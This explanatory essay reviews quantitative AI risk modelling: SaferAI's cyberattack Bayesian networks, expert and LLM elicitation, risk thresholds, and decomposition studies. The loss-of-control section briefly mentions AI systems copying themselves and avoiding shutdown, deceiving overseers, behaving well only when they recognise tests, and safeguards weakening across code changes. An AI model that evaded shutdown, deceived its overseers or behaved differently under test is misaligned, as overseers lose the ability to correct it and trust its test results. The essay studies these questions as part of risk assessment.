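The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the experts first examine the model and make estimates alone. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately, with no obligation to agree. In this study, superforecasters led the discussion.

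In the discussion, some experts doubted that AI would bring many new gangs into ransomware, because the hardest part of entering the business is getting established criminals to trust you, and better software wouldn't change that. The experts also disagreed about extortion, since an AI that is good at hacking puzzles may not be good at negotiating.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. SaferAI checked whether experts followed this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement much better than others. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be about a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of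 difficulty.

Asking people about all nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight, prompting it to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware scenario, which both people and the LLM had estimated, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human and LLM estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The LLM also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve the easier ones.

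*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is mainly about how to evaluate such LLM panels, not how to use them in a risk model. It mentions an earlier study in which LLMs' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

### Damage at three levels of ability

SaferAI compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical AI that solves every task on both benchmarks. The table shows the most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The values for the two cases with AI are based on the LLM's estimates.

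| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Yearly damage at 200 attempts per gang | $102m | $240m | $470m |

The success rates and damage in the two AI columns come from multiplying the most likely values, so they only roughly match the simulation's results. They also leave out any increase in attempts per gang. The uncertainty is very wide. For late-2025 AI, the middle 90% of estimates of the number of gangs runs from 4 to 58. The human experts expected much larger increases, and their distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

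Late-2025 AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the damage fell. The LLM's explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the fall is an artefact of how SaferAI turned ranges into averages. For quantities, it used a distribution with the mean

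(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

SaferAI found that the LLM often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. This can lower the mean even when the LLM's best guess is that AI makes no difference. For example, suppose a baseline estimate has a lowest value of 4, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of 24. If the LLM keeps the 4 and the 10 but lowers the highest value to 28, the mean falls to 12.

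For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates depended more on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI suggests this is because BountyBench is more realistic and has harder tasks. How the team assigned the benchmarks to factors probably matters too. BountyBench informs three stages whose chances of success start at 60%, 50% and 70%, so perfect AI could make success at all three nearly five times as likely. The two stages of the break-in that depend on Cybench start at 65% and 80%, so perfect AI would less than double the chance of success at both. BountyBench also informs the number of gangs and attempts, which have no upper limit. The experts' greater dependence on BountyBench is therefore weak evidence that it is the better test.

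The stages where attackers most often fail also changed. SaferAI measured each stage's share of the difficulty by taking the logarithm of its probability and dividing by the sum for all stages. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a victim's system was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network, but with late-2025 AI the order reversed. This reversal is fragile. SaferAI's best guesses for the chance of success without AI were 70% for gaining privileges and 65% for moving through the network, which already made moving through the network the bigger obstacle. The original ranking must therefore depend on the distributions around those guesses. Initial entry was the second-biggest obstacle both without AI and with late-2025 AI, and its share of the difficulty fell once AI could solve both benchmarks. A defender could use such a ranking to decide what to strengthen first.

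### A network for a risk threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose a network for judging whether AI has pushed cyber risk past a level that society should tolerate. Many AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these usually treat risk as a yes-or-no matter and rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant". The sample threshold in the January 2026 white paper is also defined in words. AI crosses it if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it changes the threat landscape suddenly. The network is meant to replace such wording with measurable variables.

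The white paper illustrates this with phishing. The variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can tailor them to a victim, how much of a campaign it can automate, and how well countermeasures work. The final node could give a probability for each of several states, such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". In SaferAI's models the equivalent output is an amount of money, and somebody else has to decide how much is too much. Jackson and colleagues' approach also requires that kind of decision, since they accept that statistics can't determine what is intolerable.

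The network is meant to take in many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, attempts by testers to misuse a system, incident reports and expert opinion, and to raise or lower its probabilities in response. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has crossed the threshold, and that a worrying test result has an 80% chance of appearing if AI has crossed it and a 20% chance if AI hasn't. Seeing that result raises the probability that AI has crossed the threshold to 31%.

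Some of the evidence in the white paper would need more careful handling. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. AI may have contributed, but so may other changes in crime and in how people count attacks. The volume node therefore needs parents besides AI, or the whole increase will count as evidence of AI's effect. An experiment gives clearer evidence, because 54% of recipients clicked on messages from an automated AI system, the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages.

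### What the models hold fixed

SaferAI assumes that the risk factors are independent once the benchmark scores are known. A more capable AI still raises several factors together, because the benchmark nodes are common causes. The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, so one person's high answers stay together, whereas the 2023 MTAIR model mixed different reviewers' answers freely. The assumption does exclude other common causes, such as a police crackdown that could reduce both the number of gangs and how often each one attacks.

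The models also hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. In the table above, if better defences brought the success rate with the strongest AI back down to 6.4%, yearly damage would be about $215 million instead of $470 million. Jackson and colleagues include countermeasures as nodes, so an analyst can compare defences.

Nobody has checked SaferAI's estimates of AI's effect against real incidents. Incident reports seldom record whether attackers used AI, and victims often keep attacks secret. As attackers come to use AI routinely, attacks made without AI will also become harder to find for comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network the information available before a known AI-aided attack and seeing whether it would have predicted the attack.

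### Past the top of the scale

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, AI systems still scored well below the maximum on the benchmarks used for its nodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer tested. The best recorded agent found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws, though this probably understated what the best AI could do, because the public leaderboard lacked results for newer systems. Scores were also rising quickly, as GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues noted a growing problem with saturation, where AI systems solve so much of a benchmark that it no longer shows how capable they are.

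SaferAI's network estimates the same damage for every AI that solves the hardest task, however capable, so its range ends at the "both benchmarks solved" column. Covering more capable AIs requires harder tests and new expert estimates. SaferAI is working on adding more realistic tests, such as simulated computer networks for AI systems to attack. But its method would have to become faster to keep up with AI progress, since a single scenario took the human experts two months.

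SaferAI also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so its models overstate the immediate danger if safeguards keep some attackers from using the best systems. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards.

### From cyberattack to loss of control

SaferAI planned to move on to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and then to loss of control. Each stage has a thinner record of past incidents than the one before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can base their estimates on decades of incidents, but experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

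For loss of control, SaferAI has turned to a more qualitative approach instead of adapting the cyber networks. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), including a SaferAI researcher, argue that every stage of the cyber method fails for this risk. There is no accepted catalogue of steps, no past catastrophe to set a baseline, and no mature test of whether an AI is inclined to escape control.

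One study examines an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, that uses AI agents to write its own code. It traces who is supposed to control what, and how that control could fail without any single part breaking, rather than multiplying probabilities. For example, the documents name someone who can expand an AI's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce it. Reviewers check each change to the code, but no published procedure checks whether many acceptable changes have together weakened the safeguards. These findings could help a modeller choose nodes and arrows for a later network, though other analysts might represent the company differently.

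A usable test result may be available before the rest of the network is built. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on behaviour that might lead to loss of control, then compares the scores with how often the systems fail in 20 contained scenarios. Across 13 systems, the score and the average failure rate correlated at 0.84, but with so few systems the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The score could serve as a root node, as Cybench does in SaferAI's models, but both it and the failure rates come from artificial tests. A system that recognised the tests could behave well in all of them, so the network would also need a node for whether good behaviour continues in real use.

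## Whether added structure improves the estimate

A graph of AI risk could let people inspect the reasoning, help them make better decisions, or make the final probability more accurate. It could do one of these without doing the others. A model with wrong numbers can still help a group agree on a sensible plan, and an accurate forecaster may be unable to explain a forecast.

### Opening the reasoning to inspection

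In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that nobody had modelled how AI would destroy the world. In an excerpt in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he says he asked many well-informed people for such a model and found none, and he invites people worried about AI to publish their models so that others can discuss the assumptions. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case.

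Taken literally, the complaint was out of date, since Pilditch had published a complete network and its code the year before. In *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Brenton suggested that the 2023 MTAIR model might satisfy Cowen. Samuel Dylan Martin, one of its builders, replied that it plausibly counts as a model of the process because it follows a series of causal steps, each conditional on the last. Martin thought that only the technical steps need equations. Work on COVID, for example, combined a mathematical model of infection with judgements about how the public would respond. Similarly, nobody has equations for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build nuclear weapons.

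Another reader doubted that this would satisfy an economist, who would want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves. The MTAIR chain takes as an input the claim that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, which is the step Cowen would want explained. Someone else sent Cowen a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deception than people are at oversight. Its author says Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

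The published models show their assumptions, as Cowen asked, but they don't include a mechanism tested against data, which he also wanted. It may be impossible to test one in advance. One reader pointed out that ten million years ago, nobody could have tested a model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The example shows that a danger can be real without a tested model of it, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real.

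Visible assumptions have already helped readers find mistakes. Pilditch's tables show that he multiplied two figures of 65% that both seem to cover feasibility, and Bates's readers could challenge the way he averaged his results. Neither problem would be visible in an essay that only gave a risk of about 2%. Jackson and colleagues suggest also recording the evidence and confidence behind every parameter. The people maintaining the model could then check which assumptions no longer held when a more capable AI system came out or a new kind of attack appeared.

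This openness has limits. A reader can see from the graph that Carlsmith gives the alignment premise 40%, but not why. Detailed models of attacks could also help attackers. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to share general findings widely but give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted bodies. The public may therefore be unable to check some of the models that regulators rely on most.

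### A reactor study and some old oil platforms

SaferAI's main precedent for putting numbers on AI risk is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. Nuclear regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do so. One technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

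The study drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, not from the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, developed from events of this kind.

A single accident is only moderate evidence for the study's ranking of causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of serious accidents start with minor failures if the ranking is right and 20% if it is wrong. One such accident would raise the probability that the ranking is right from 50% to 80%. It is much weaker evidence of whether the study's overall probability was accurate. The commission later set a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors at that limit would average one damaged core a century, so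 checking the overall probability takes a very long time even in the nuclear industry.

WASH-1400 is good evidence that an imperfect model can expose hidden assumptions and draw attention to neglected causes. It also gave regulators a way to set explicit limits. But a fault tree can draw attention to a neglected cause only if someone has included that cause in the tree. A reactor has known components, and engineers can list most of the ways they fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems, by contrast, work in open-ended settings, make decisions that people can't easily follow, and may produce errors that look like correct answers.

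Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation that keeps the systematic search for hazards but drops exact probabilities. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to possible harms, document their assumptions, and place each risk in a band. This keeps much of what was useful in the reactor study without relying on failure records that don't exist.

MTAIR's precedent, the agreement about oil platforms off Santa Barbara, came from the Rigs-to-Reefs project. That project was about a decision from the start. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, shipping interests and government agencies had disagreed for decades, and the model gave them specific assumptions, objectives and options to discuss. 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, and California's legislature then passed it into law almost unanimously.

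The result is impressive, but it comes from people who promote this kind of modelling, and there was no comparison group that negotiated without a model. Agreement also doesn't show that the model's forecasts were right. Agreement is harder to reach on AI risk. The platforms already existed, the organisations could choose from a list of options, and the legislature had the authority to carry out the result. Disputes about AI cross national borders and are partly about whether the danger exists.

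Some disagreement may not correspond to any node in a graph. In an earlier forecasting exercise, superforecasters and AI safety researchers agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. MTAIR's builders suspect that many of the superforecasters distrusted abstract arguments for catastrophe in general. Someone with that view may not reject any particular premise, so the only number they could change may be the weight on the whole argument.

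Structured discussion has still identified questions that could change people's minds. In a collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI, one of the strongest cruxes that could resolve by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unpersuaded by the theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Knowing this helps funders decide which tests to support, even if the two groups never agree on a probability of catastrophe.

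### Ask about the outcome or the steps?

Under SaferAI's announcement of its cyberattack models, a commenter called Fabien guessed that cybersecurity experts would give more accurate estimates if somebody told them what a new AI system could do and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. SaferAI instead asks about separate stages of an attack and multiplies the answers.

Fabien's main objection is that the multiplication can leave out considerations large enough to change the result. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals may start attacking. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and attackers will run out of easy targets. Defenders may use the same AI to find faults in their own software. Experts can take all of this into account when they estimate total damage, but not when they estimate the chance of getting into a network. Asking about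 damage directly also lets them use everything they know about an AI system, not just its scores on two benchmarks.

Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier and agreed on the answers more readily. Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

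Kryś answered that experts asked a broad question may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions get them all to consider the same scenario, so any remaining spread in their answers reflects real disagreement. He accepted, though, that averaging over experts' different views of the world might be an advantage of the broad question, and that SaferAI hadn't tested this. He was also unsure whether the benefit of asking easier questions remains after the model recombines the answers.

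Fabien and Kryś disagree less about the other benefits of structure. Fabien supports asking experts to explain their estimates, with explicit models if necessary, because others can then audit them. Kryś values the model partly because it shows where the risk comes from, which a single estimate of damage wouldn't do. Structure could have both benefits even if the direct estimate were more accurate.

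Kryś cited the elicitation textbook *Uncertain Judgments*, which supports detailed questions with three studies from 1988 to 1996. He noted that the studies are old and may not apply to models like SaferAI's. The company hopes to use both methods and compare them, but hasn't yet had the time or the money to pay the experts.

### What the experiments found

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several components, which the researchers multiplied together. The table gives the average error for ten quantities, where ×2 means the answer was twice or half the true value.

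| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | ×1.8 | ×1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | ×1.2 | ×1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | ×4.9 | ×46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | ×10.5 | ×19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | ×33.9 | ×1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | ×7.8 | ×11.0 |
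| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | ×20.0 | ×15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | ×93.3 | ×1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | ×17.4 | ×10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | ×45.7 | ×6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large quantities, although for shoes and trousers the improvement was not statistically significant. It made estimates of three of the four small quantities worse. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

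Their reanalysis of two earlier studies found a similar pattern. For six large, uncertain quantities in one study, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. For five smaller, less uncertain quantities, direct estimates were better, wrong by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates.

They think decomposition works when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet these conditions, because people were as uncertain about each part as about the total. Errors in the same direction compound. If someone overestimates two components by 20% each, the product is 44% too high. The same error in all six of Carlsmith's premises would make his result about three times as high as it should be.

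These findings support SaferAI's method more than Carlsmith's. Yearly damage from ransomware is a large and unfamiliar quantity, and the number of gangs may be easier to estimate than the total. A risk of 5% or 20% is not extreme in the same sense, and it isn't obviously easier to judge whether humanity would lose power after a trillion dollars of damage than to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme value but didn't test any, so their experiment isn't direct evidence about risk estimates as low as one in a million.

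Evidence about forecasts is sparse. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. Two studies that made this comparison found that decomposition improved forecasts. In one, forecasters separately estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation in a data series. In the other, they separately estimated the effects of several simultaneous special events. Lawrence and colleagues warn that decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering many questions tires people out.

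The essay notes that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is very different from multiplying the probabilities of one-off events. One reader added that people asked to decompose a question probably also think about it for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra effort. Another offered sports betting as a counterexample, since a team's chance of winning the World Cup depends on its chances in each match. But forecasters can learn from records of many past matches, and they have no such records for AI takeovers.

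Direct estimates of AI risk can be compared with estimates made by multiplying a chain of answers, but there are no outcomes to show which kind is more accurate. Bates's respondents gave much higher direct estimates than their own chains of answers implied. Eli Lifland's six answers to Carlsmith's questions multiply to 30%, but Lifland put the risk at 35–40% when asked about a wider range of AI-related catastrophes.

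The essay proposes a test that would need only four forecasters. For each question, they would be randomly assigned to decompose it or use some other method, and would have 20 minutes to answer. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Giving both methods equal time would remove the effect of extra effort. If the questions were about AI and resolved within a year or two, the results would be more relevant than any from 1994, but the experiment still wouldn't test forecasts about extinction.

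### How false precision arises

Participants in the AI risk workshop warned that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy". A more detailed graph needs more inputs. When there is little data for them, each new input is another guess, but the result can still be calculated to many decimal places.

The range around the answer can also be too narrow if an analyst assumes that errors are independent when they tend to move together. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all four errors move together, the factor is 16. Jackson and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to move together in cyberattacks, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

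Omissions are another source of error, and they can make an estimate too high or too low. Those that Fabien lists include a surge of new attackers, which would raise the damage, and better defences, which would lower it.

In other cases the result depends mostly on a placeholder. Pilditch's result, for example, depends mostly on his guess of 20% for the susceptibility of the AGI's setting, and the logic in the rest of the network does not make that guess more credible.

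Workshop participants doubted that greater complexity is worthwhile with the data now available. Several rough sources of evidence may be enough for an estimate to the nearest power of ten, which shows the uncertainty more clearly than a figure such as 1.68%.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

A sensitivity check varies one input over a plausible range and records how much the result changes. Errors matter less in inputs that hardly change the result, so the analyst can look for better evidence on inputs that change the conclusion completely. The check can't find missing nodes or arrows, however. For example, varying the numbers in Pilditch's network can't show whether feasibility has no effect on how dangerous a completed AGI would be, because that independence follows from the arrows he drew.

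Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers. One way to rank the inputs is by Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a total among the factors that produced it. Each factor's share is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could change.

For example, suppose ten gangs each make one attack with a 5% chance of success, for an average of 0.5 successes. AI then doubles both the number of gangs and the chance of success, which raises the average to 2. Doubling the gangs adds 0.5 successes if that change comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is the average of the two, 0.75. The higher success rate also gets 0.75, and the two shares add up to the whole increase of 1.5.

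If the order of the shares stays the same with every expert's answers, a defender has more reason to act on it. But all the experts fill in the same graph, so if the graph leaves out how defenders respond, every ranking will too. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat a stable ranking as a sign that the model is internally coherent, not as proof that it matches the world.

Experiments can test some individual inputs, such as how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but even if every input is right, the total could be wrong if the model combines them badly. For cyberattacks, modellers could also compare the total with past losses. Workshop participants cautioned that sources differ widely in how much damage they report, so a model might match one set of records and not another.

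SaferAI plans to compare its detailed estimates with direct ones, which would be another way to test the combination. A large gap would show that at least one method is flawed, but not which one. A small gap would be reassuring only if the experts hadn't adjusted their direct answers to match the model.

How much checking a model needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues think a rough or low estimate may be good enough for choosing between safety measures, as long as it identifies the more effective one. Deciding that a system is safe enough to release may require a cautious upper estimate. A stable ranking can support a choice between measures, but it doesn't provide an upper limit on the danger from paths that the graph omits.
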